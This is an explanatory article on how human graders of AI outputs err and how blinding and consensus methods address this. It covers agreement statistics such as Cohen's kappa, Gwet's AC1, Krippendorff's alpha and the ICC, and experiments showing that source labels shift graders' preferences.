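# Blinding and Multi-Grader Consensus in Human Evaluation of AI Outputs

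## How people grade AI outputs, and where error enters

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people called graders score, rank or accept what an AI system has produced, such as a reply to a patient or a piece of code. Developers use these grades to train and compare AI systems, and the grades also inform decisions about whether a system is safe to release. Graders make errors, and two remedies are common. Blinding hides from a grader who or what made the output, and sometimes what other graders thought of it. Consensus methods turn several graders' verdicts into one grade by averaging, voting, discussion or a further grader's ruling.

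In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on several scales from 1 to 5. They had attended the same 90-minute calibration session, used the same written description of every score, and did not know which AI model had written which answer. They still disagreed on "boundaries", the scale for how clear the chatbot was about its own limits. Psychiatrist A gave 170 of the answers a 4, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those same answers a 2. A explained afterwards that an answer was good enough if it did not pose as therapy and pointed the user towards professional help. C gave a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised at how few answers did.

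Graders can also choose opposite ends of a scale. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated chatbot conversations and agreed fairly well overall. But their most common disagreement, accounting for 63 of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

### Why people still grade, and in what formats

An answer key would settle most of this, but much of what people ask of AI doesn't have one. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." In psychiatry, the grader can't see the outcome that matters, whether the user seeks help and gets better, because it happens months later.

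Even with an answer key, somebody has to judge whether each answer matches it. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models on real patient records from ten Chinese hospitals and compared each model's answer with a physician-checked diagnosis. One record's diagnosis was diffuse cutaneous systemic sclerosis with a renal crisis, and a model answered systemic sclerosis with a renal crisis. Under the physicians' rules, that answer was partly right and earned one point out of two because it left out the subtype, a grade that string comparison would not have produced.

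Automated software tests give a clear pass or fail, but they measure something narrower than what a project's maintainers want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have been rejected, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among the maintainers. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The AI models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so that proportion is probably out of date.

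The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges remain necessary, even though the researchers built an AI judge. The AI judge opens the AI's work and a human's in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work.

Graders mostly work in one of three formats. In the first, they score each output on a scale. In *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model*, for example, three glaucoma specialists gave each answer a 1 if it could seriously mislead a patient, a 2 if it was borderline and a 3 if it was free of errors. A scale measures how good an output is if graders use the numbers the same way, but they often don't. In the psychiatry study, grader A's scores averaged 4.19 across all the scales, while grader C's averaged 3.64.

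Asking graders to pick the better of two outputs avoids the problem of some grading more harshly than others, since a harsh grader and a generous grader can easily make the same pick. Developers who train AI on human feedback commonly collect grades this way, then fit a program (a "reward model") that predicts which output people would prefer. However, the pick doesn't show whether either output was good.

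The remaining format, accept or reject, is the closest to decisions at work, but a small change in judgment can flip the verdict on work near the threshold. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers, who did not know the source, accepted only 68% of them, even though they judged the human patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to something they would merge. Some of the rejections may have other causes. The maintainers were working on old issues without their usual automated checks, and presumably a colleague had often made the original decision.

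### A model of the error in a grade

It helps to write a grade as a sum:

**grade = true quality + shared bias + grader bias + source effect + noise**

*True quality* is the grade the output deserves on the question asked. The sum assumes that such a grade exists, which psychiatrists A and C might dispute.

*Shared bias* is error that most graders make in the same direction. In one design task that the Center for AI Safety describes, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and malformed. Graders who looked only at the picture would all overrate the work, so adding more of them would not correct the error.

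*Grader bias* is one grader's steady tendency, which the others do not share. Psychiatrist C, for example, gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 answers. Grader bias is measured here against the average of the pool of graders, so grader biases cancel out across the pool by definition, and any bias of the whole pool counts as shared bias. Which biases count as shared therefore depends on whom the organisers recruit. If all three psychiatrists had thought like C, the strictness would have been invisible in the data.

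The *source effect* is the change in a grade caused by the grader's belief about who or what made the output. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of code reviewers about eight kinds of change. For all eight, reviewers were less willing to accept a revision without further explanation if it came from an AI than if it came from a human, although both had passed the automated checks. The survey recorded what reviewers said they would do, which is weaker evidence than grades they actually gave. Reviewers may also have reasonable grounds for wanting more explanation from an AI. The source effect is an error only if the grade is meant to measure the quality of the particular output.

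*Noise* is the rest of the error, which varies unpredictably from grade to grade. It includes a grader's peculiar reaction to one case (pattern noise) and the difference between the same grader's verdicts on the same case on different days (occasion noise). Both terms come from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, which calls grader bias "level noise".

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the grades, and the criterion for 15.8%. They attributed the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise.

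That reading attributes too much of the variance to noise. Their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians looking at the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. So about 60% of the variance comes from physicians differing over the same answer, and very little of that comes from some being stricter than others. The other 40% or so is what physicians agree on, which includes both true quality and any shared bias, and the grades can't be used to separate the two.

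In the psychiatry study, by contrast, steady differences between graders caused much of the error. The grading format may explain part of this contrast, since Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that yes-or-no grades can hide structure that a longer scale would reveal. They also could not separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Occasion noise can be large. They cite pathologists who agreed with their own earlier readings of breast biopsies with atypical cells only 53% of the time.

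Averaging grades from several graders reduces the error from grader bias and noise, but not from shared bias. In an invented example on a five-point scale, grader bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, and shared bias adds 0.3 to every grade. For a single grader, grader bias and noise combine to a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.8²), or about 0.94. Averaging the grades of *n* graders who judge separately divides this figure by √*n*, giving 0.47 with four graders and 0.24 with sixteen. The shared bias stays at 0.3, so with sixteen graders it is larger than the remaining error from grader bias and noise.

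Adding graders reduces grader bias and noise. Source blinding addresses the source effect, which averaging handles badly. If some graders favour AI work and others dislike it, their leanings partly cancel, but a dislike common to all graders remains however many are added. Neither method removes a shared bias toward features of the work itself. For example, polished work with little substance looks just as polished when its source is hidden.

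Grader bias affects comparisons between AI models a little less than it affects single grades. A bias that raises every output's grade equally doesn't change the ranking, and a strict grader who grades every model's work is equally strict with all of them. When graders split the work, random assignment can help in a similar way. Two of METR's maintainers came from the same project, and METR divided that project's patches between them at random so that any difference in strictness would not systematically affect one AI model. Shared bias distorts a comparison when it favours some outputs over others, as a preference for polish would.

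The model also separates reliability from validity, which people often confuse. *Reliability* is whether repeated grading gives the same result, and *validity* is whether that result measures what it should. Grader bias and noise lower reliability, and agreement statistics can detect them. Shared bias lowers validity, as does a source effect common to all the graders, but agreement can still be excellent. METR's study has examples of both problems. Its automated tests should return the same verdict on the same patch every time, but they don't measure what the maintainers were judging, which was the right thing to assess. The maintainers' verdicts were somewhat inconsistent.

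### What "double-blind" means

Reports often describe AI evaluations as "double-blind", and readers tend to take this as a mark of quality. The term has at least three meanings relevant here.

In the DeepSeek study by Yang and colleagues, two physicians from the relevant specialty graded seven models' answers on each record. They could not see which model had written an answer or what grades the other physician had given. To hide the models, the researchers copied all the answers into plain text to remove layout that might identify a model, labelled them with codes such as Model A to Model G, and shuffled the order for each patient. The physicians scored diagnoses 0, 1 or 2, and marked the answers to twelve questions about each record "agree" or "disagree". Only this first round of grades was independent. Where the two physicians differed, they searched the medical literature and reached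 a consensus in discussion with a third, senior physician.

In a drug trial, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the investigators know who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo, but people use the term inconsistently. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) cites a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of people they thought the term covered. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites a survey of trial authors that found 18 different combinations of groups actually blinded across 200 "double blind" trials. About one in five of those trials had not blinded patients, care providers or data collectors.

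Google DeepMind used "double-blind" in yet another sense for its August 2026 pilot. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the developer cannot see the test questions and the outside evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Previously, either the evaluator gave the developer the questions, which the developer might then train on, or the developer gave the evaluator the weights, its most valuable property. In the pilot, both went into a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud, with cryptographic checks that neither side's material leaked to the other. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation organisation AVERI tested it first, using unreleased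 questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions.

This arrangement guards against contamination, which inflates a model's score when the model has already been exposed to the questions. That error enters the output before anyone grades it, so the sum above doesn't include it. The evaluators knew whose model they were testing, so if people had graded the answers, a source effect could have biased the grades as easily as in an open test.

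CONSORT advises against using "double blind" without defining it. Under item 20a, authors state who was blinded (patients, care providers, outcome assessors or analysts), and under item 20b they describe how. Lang and Stroup go further and propose replacing the terms "single", "double" and "triple" with a table that has a row for each group, showing what information the researchers withheld from the group, how they withheld it, and whether the group remained unaware of it.

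The DeepSeek study would need two entries in such a table for the same physicians, one for whether they saw the models' names and one for whether they saw each other's grades, because hiding each protects against a different error. Only hiding the names addresses the source effect. Hiding the grades keeps one physician's mistake from spreading to the other, which matters because averaging reduces error as expected only when graders make their mistakes independently.

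## How agreement between graders is measured

An organiser can measure how much a grade depends on the grader by having two or more people grade the same outputs separately and comparing the results. Several statistics summarise that comparison, and for the same grades one can be close to 0 while another is above 0.8.

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. With more than two graders, it is the average over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that occurs by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that makes up 95% of all verdicts. Two graders who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

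### Cohen's kappa, worked by hand

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa (κ) in 1960 as a way to subtract the luck. For two graders,

**κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)**

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders' verdicts were independent but each grader used every category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

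Suppose that two graders mark 100 AI answers as correct or wrong:

| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 83 | 8 | 91 |
| **A: wrong** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 83 + 2 = 85 of the 100 answers, so Pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "correct" 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.819 of the time and both would say "wrong" 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009 of the time, so Pₑ is 0.828. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.022 / 0.172, or about 0.13.

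Now suppose the verdicts are balanced. The graders agree on "correct" 43 times and on "wrong" 42 times, and they split 8 and 7 as before. Agreement is still 85%, but A now says "correct" 51 times and B 50 times, so Pₑ drops to 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

### Why rare categories pull kappa down

People call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox." Writing kappa as 1 − (1 − Pₒ) / (1 − Pₑ), which is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance, helps explain it. Both pairs of graders disagreed 15 times. In the balanced case, that is a good result because chance would have produced 50 disagreements. In the skewed case, chance would have produced only about 17, because two people who nearly always say "correct" rarely disagree.

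The verdicts of "wrong" show the same pattern. In the first table, at least one grader marked 17 answers wrong, but both graders marked only two of them wrong. In the balanced case, both did so for 42 out of 57. Anyone using the first pair of graders to find faulty answers would have good reason to worry, but could not tell this from the 85% agreement rate.

Kappa is uninformative when one grader puts every output in the same category. If one grader calls everything correct, the observed agreement is the share of outputs that the other grader calls correct. The expected agreement is the same number, so kappa is 0 however often the two agree. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two graders checked samples of an AI pipeline's work, most of which was right, and kappa was 0.000 wherever one of them had used only the dominant category. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports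 a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the graders matched on 13 of 14 AI models, and also for one on which they matched on all 14. The second 0.00 must be a convention, because the formula divides zero by zero when both graders put everything in the same category.

Skewed verdicts are common in AI evaluation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes this of safety evaluation, where nearly every answer to a question such as "Did the model refuse?" may be "no". That study used AI judges, but agreement is calculated the same way for human graders.

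Kappa is also unstable when one category is rare. Changing two of the 15 disagreements in the first table, one in each direction, to cases where both graders said "wrong" would raise kappa from 0.13 to 0.31. A confidence interval is therefore especially important for a kappa from a small, skewed sample.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet developed AC1 in response to these problems. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presents it as a more stable alternative to kappa. The formula has the same shape, but a different quantity takes the place of Pₑ:

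**AC1 = (Pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)**

π is the share of outputs that a grader put in one of the two categories, averaged over the two graders. In the first table π is (0.91 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.905, so γ is 2 × 0.905 × 0.095 = 0.172 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172), or about 0.82. With the balanced verdicts, γ is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa.

To define γ, Gwet assumes that a grader is certain about some outputs and guesses at random on the rest. Agreement counts as luck only if it involves a random guess. Nobody can observe which outputs were guessed, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts split, since an even split may be a sign of guessing. The estimate is 4π(1 − π), which gives 34% in the first table. Two graders agree by luck on half of such outputs, so γ is 17%. With two categories, γ can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's expected agreement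 can approach 1.

### The dispute over which to trust

A study of scientific peer review shows how much depends on the choice. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists grade 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People had written some of the reviews, and three AI systems had written the others. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how significant it was, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it had enough evidence behind it. A second scientist independently graded the criticisms of 27 papers, which gave these figures:

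| Question | Criticisms written by | Number | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | People | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Correct? | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significant? (three levels) | Both | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? | Both | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The top row closely resembles the invented table. Kim and colleagues attributed the gap between the statistics to the kappa paradox and made AC1 their main measure. They concluded that verdicts on correctness and evidence were largely stable, and that significance was the most subjective question. Raw agreement supports that ordering, but kappa partly reverses it and is lowest for verdicts on evidence.

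The scientists agreed much better on which AI criticisms were mistaken than on which human ones were, but AC1 barely reflects this difference between the top two rows. It is 0.81 for the human criticisms and 0.84 for the AI ones, while kappa is 0.12 and 0.47. Working back from the published figures, and assuming that the first and second graders were about equally strict, at least one scientist rejected about 98 of the human criticisms, and both rejected only about 11 of them. For the AI criticisms, the numbers are about 67 and 25. The disagreement over rejections may be partly due to the instructions, which told graders to mark a criticism as not correct if they had any slight doubt, and to the lack of a calibration session.

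The best argument for AC1 is that it depends less on the mix of outputs. Suppose two graders each give the right verdict 92% of the time, on good and bad answers alike, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 85% of the time on any batch, but kappa varies enormously with the proportion of good answers:

| Answers that are truly correct | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
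| 90% | 85% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 98% | 85% | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The graders are equally skilled in every row. A team that used the same graders on a better AI model would see kappa fall and might wrongly conclude that the graders had become careless. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* places the start of the problem where one category passes about 60%. That seems early, because with these graders kappa is still 0.70 when 60% of the answers are correct, and it falls steeply only at higher percentages.

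In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs agreed between 88% and 100% of the time, while the lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757. The study, which Gwet co-wrote, favours AC1 because it stays closer to percent agreement. But AC1 is meant to correct percent agreement for chance, so staying close to it is a doubtful advantage.

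Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue against AC1. They point out that its correction for luck, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two unrelated graders with the same habits would *disagree*. As verdicts become more lopsided, graders agree by luck more often, so the correction should grow, but Gwet's shrinks. As a result, AC1 can be high even when the graders' verdicts are unrelated. If the two graders in the first table had assigned their verdicts at random, at the same rates, AC1 would have been about 0.79, only slightly below the 0.82 they actually got. In Vach and Gerke's own example, two graders each call 10% of cases negative and never pick the same ones, which is the worst agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

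*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement. It is calculated from a model of how graders would behave without the agreement of interest, so replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated. Even so, both sides sometimes write as if one formula gave the true amount of chance agreement. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost all specialists consider percent agreement the most flawed index, but that they have not settled on a model of chance. They disagree on whether the estimate should depend on the number of categories, the skew of the verdicts or the difficulty of the task.

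For grading AI outputs, the choice of statistic should depend on how the grades will be used. Kappa is the better measure when the aim is to catch the few bad outputs. In the last row of the table of 92%-accurate graders, about four in five "wrong" verdicts are given to correct answers, and the AC1 of 0.82 does not reflect this. Percent agreement directly measures how often a second grader would return the same verdict, and AC1 adds little to it. It is safest to publish the four counts, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

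### More graders, missing grades and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa handles only two graders. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any fixed number by counting pairs. If three graders split two to one on an output, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the agreement on that output is 1/3. In general, for *n* graders of whom *n*ⱼ choose category *j*, it is

**Pᵢ = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]**

Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all outputs. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. The formula is then the same as Cohen's.

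Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all graders' verdicts pooled together, while Cohen's kappa uses each grader's verdicts separately. The results differ when one grader is stricter. If A accepts 80 outputs out of 100 and B accepts 50 of those 80 and nothing else, Cohen's kappa is 0.40 but Fleiss' is 0.34. Cohen's is higher because its estimate of chance agreement is lower when graders differ in strictness, so this kind of grader bias reduces it less.

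*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with disagreement:

**α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ**

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated when some grades are missing, so it suits large batches in which no grader sees every item. The analyst also chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. For plain categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so if psychiatrist A gave a chatbot's answer a 4 and psychiatrist C gave it a 2, that would count four times as much as a 4 against a 3. Alpha pools the verdicts as Fleiss' kappa does, with a small correction for sample size. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, incorrectly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two graders. Alpha and both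 kappas round to 0.13 on the first table, so alpha does not avoid the paradox.

For two graders using an ordered scale, *weighted kappa* also gives partial credit for near misses. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the graders disagreed most about how easily people could access and deploy each AI model, but these disagreements were always by one step. Kappa with squared weights was 0.912, and ordinary kappa was lower because it counts every mismatch as total disagreement. Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on the scale, since a single step between "acceptable" and "harmful" may be the only one that matters.

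### The intraclass correlation for numerical scores

For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out the usual model. The grade that grader *j* gives to output *i* is

**Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ**

where μ is the overall average, αᵢ is how far the output lies above or below it, βⱼ is grader bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. Each of the last three has a variance. Writing them as V(output), V(grader) and V(noise), the ICC for a single grader is

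**ICC(A,1) = V(output) / [V(output) + V(grader) + V(noise)]**

The A stands for *absolute agreement*, so graders have to give the same number. A *consistency* ICC leaves out V(grader), so graders only have to rank and space the outputs the same way. If one grader gives three outputs 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC and the ordinary correlation are both 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. Consistency is enough if every grader grades every output and only the ranking matters. Absolute agreement is the right choice if the score must meet a fixed threshold or if different graders grade different outputs.

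The other distinction is between one grader and the average of *k* graders. For the average, the formula divides the two error terms by *k*:

**ICC(A,k) = V(output) / [V(output) + (V(grader) + V(noise)) / k]**

In the earlier five-point example, grader bias had a variance of 0.5² = 0.25 and noise a variance of 0.8² = 0.64. Suppose the true quality of the outputs has a variance of 1. A single grader's ICC is then 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.64) = 0.53 for absolute agreement and 1 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.61 for consistency. For the mean of four graders, the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.82. Because the same grading exercise can yield such different values, readers need to know whether a reported ICC measures absolute agreement or consistency, and whether it applies to a single grader or to the mean of several.

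In Li and colleagues' study, twelve graduate students scored 150 items from six AI benchmarks. When they used a scale from 0 to 5, the panel's ICC was 0.957 overall and 0.899 on the 25 items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions. If these figures are for the mean of all twelve students' scores, as the description of them as panel reliability suggests, the formula implies an ICC for a single student of about 0.65 overall and about 0.43 on MT-Bench. A company that relied on the panel's 0.90 but hired one grader per answer would get far noisier grades than it expected.

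The ICC also has a version of the prevalence problem. If the outputs in the example above were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the single-grader ICC would fall from 0.53 to 0.22 even though the graders had not changed. This problem arises when comparing several good AI models, because their outputs are similar in quality.

### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often translate these numbers into words. The best-known scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who published it in 1977:

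| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch drew up the bands to discuss a worked example about diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guideline. No experiment shows that grades become usable at 0.61.

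Krippendorff set stricter cutoffs. He advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800. These cutoffs began as a working policy in a 1969 study of television violence and have since become a convention. Haldar and Hockenmaier call 0.8 the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. James reports that researchers in medicine and psychology often treat ICC values above 0.75 as strong.

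A fixed cut-off ignores how common each verdict is. If 98% of answers are correct, two graders who are each right 99% of the time would reach a kappa of only about 0.66. Alpha would be practically the same, which is below even Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. Few evaluations could expect to find better graders. Mistakes are also more serious in some tasks than in others, so a level of agreement that is fine for comparing two chatbots' prose may be much too low for deciding whether a medical answer is dangerous. James cites researchers who would replace universal cut-offs with a comparison against what a repeat of the same grading exercise achieves, which seems more sensible.

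The Landis-Koch labels are even less suitable for AC1, because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa. Kim and colleagues apply the labels to both statistics, and their table describes agreement on the same 568 pairs of verdicts as "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* both argue against using the labels for AC1, on the ground that the two statistics are not comparable. Vach and Gerke's two graders who never chose the same negative case would have "substantial" agreement if the labels were applied to their AC1.

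### A grader's agreement with themselves

All the measures so far compare different people. *Self-agreement* (also "intra-rater" or "intra-annotator" agreement) compares a grader's verdicts with the same grader's later verdicts on the same outputs, ideally after enough time to forget the first ones. Self-agreement isolates occasion noise and can be calculated with any of the statistics above.

Researchers seldom report graders' self-agreement, which is how consistently a grader judges the same items in two rounds. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it, under 0.07%. Many of the 80,000 involved no human grading, so the percentage understates how often relevant papers report it, but 56 is still very few for a field that depends on human labels. More than half of the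 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out the interval between the two rounds, and most of the others repeated the items within the same session, when graders could remember their answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier likewise found no self-agreement figures for the human grades in existing benchmarks for AI-written text.

Abercrombie and colleagues also had crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and invited them back two weeks later to label the texts again. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same label 74.2% of the time, while different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time. Graders therefore contradicted themselves on about 26% of the items and each other on about 33%, so most of the apparent disagreement between people was also present within each person. The researchers had picked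 texts on which earlier graders disagreed, so ordinary material would probably produce more stable labels. The sample was also small, and some crowdworkers may not have been paying attention.

Inattention is less likely to explain the results in Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels the expert had invented, then repeated the whole task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The kappa between rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, compared with 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began. This was one person on an unusual task with no right answers, so the numbers may not carry over to grading chatbots, but they show that an expert who knows a labeling scheme well can still apply it inconsistently.

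Repeat grading is easy to misread when texts are chosen because graders disagreed about them the first time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two graders scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more closely than either grader's second scores correlated with their own first ones. This doesn't establish that the graders had learned to apply the scale in the same way, because the researchers had chosen many of the texts for having first scores that were far apart. Such scores tend to move closer together on a second try even if nobody has learned anything. Using a random sample would have avoided the problem.

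## How knowing the source changes a grade

To measure the source effect, experimenters keep an output the same and change only what they tell graders about its origin. If they assign the labels to graders at random, any difference in the grades beyond noise comes from the label. In a 1991 psychology experiment by Gibbs, Kushner and Mills, readers found metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet had written them than when they believed a computer program had.

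### Swapping the labels on literary passages

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. They then recruited 556 people online, who each read five of the resulting pairs and picked the passage that better fitted the named style.

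Each person was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first saw the passages marked only A and B, and picked the AI passage 55.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.1% to 58.5%). The second saw true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time (44.6% to 51.0%). The third saw the labels swapped, and picked the AI passage, now credited to Queneau, 61.5% of the time (58.4% to 64.6%).

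The headline result is a bias of 13.7 percentage points, the gap between swapped labels and true ones. Comparing the two most different conditions is a good test of whether labels matter at all. But people running an evaluation choose between true labels and no labels, and the difference between those was 7.5 points. The other 6.2 points are the boost that the AI passages got from being labeled as Queneau's.

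Calculated from the published figures, the 95% interval for the 7.5 points is about 3 to 12. This calculation treats all 2,780 choices as independent, as the published intervals also seem to. But each person made five of the choices, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

A difference of only 7.5 points can change a conclusion. The AI passages won by a small but statistically significant margin without labels, but with true labels they lost slightly more often than they won, a result statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

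One label named a celebrated author, Queneau, so the labels differed in more than human versus AI. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") only with AI models as graders, and found a similar bias. For people, some of the 7.5 points could come from respect for Queneau. About two-thirds of the human graders had never heard of the book, and excluding those who had read it made little difference, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

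A clear criterion might protect graders from the label, but the evidence for this is weak. One of the styles bans the letter *e*, and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. People chose that attempt less often when they thought it was Queneau's (6 of 33) than when they knew it was GPT-4's (12 of 31), the reverse of the overall pattern. Haverals and Martin suggest that people kept judging by the rule, but with so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Choices on the science fiction pair also went slightly against the overall pattern, though that style has no rule about letters.

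Source labels also sway AI judges. Haverals and Martin gave 13 AI models, none newer than mid-2025, the same task. The models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% with true ones, a drop more than two and a half times as large as people's. In a second experiment, models judged passages by 14 different AI writers, and reversing the labels flipped the verdict in about a third of cases. The models' stated reasons changed too. GPT-4o mini praised the Cockney spellings in one passage as lively, but called the same passage exaggerated and hard to follow when it carried an AI label.

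### Larger effects on summaries and persuasive writing

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, applied the same three conditions to more ordinary writing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, made 16,200 choices between human and AI versions of reworded encyclopaedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive essays. The table compares their results with those of Haverals and Martin. The middle three columns show how often graders chose the AI text.

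| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Drop from none to true | Gap from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 7.5 points | 13.7 points |
| Rewording (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 16.0 points | 33.2 points |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 15.8 points | 37.3 points |
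| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 14.8 points | 32.1 points |

Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of true labels as a preference for human text of "over 30%", which is a relative increase. On rewording, for example, the human text's share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, which is 16 percentage points, or about a third of 48.8%. The "over 30%" figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 13.7 percentage points from the literary experiment. The change from no labels to true labels is the measure that matters for blinding, and it was about twice as large as in the literary experiment.

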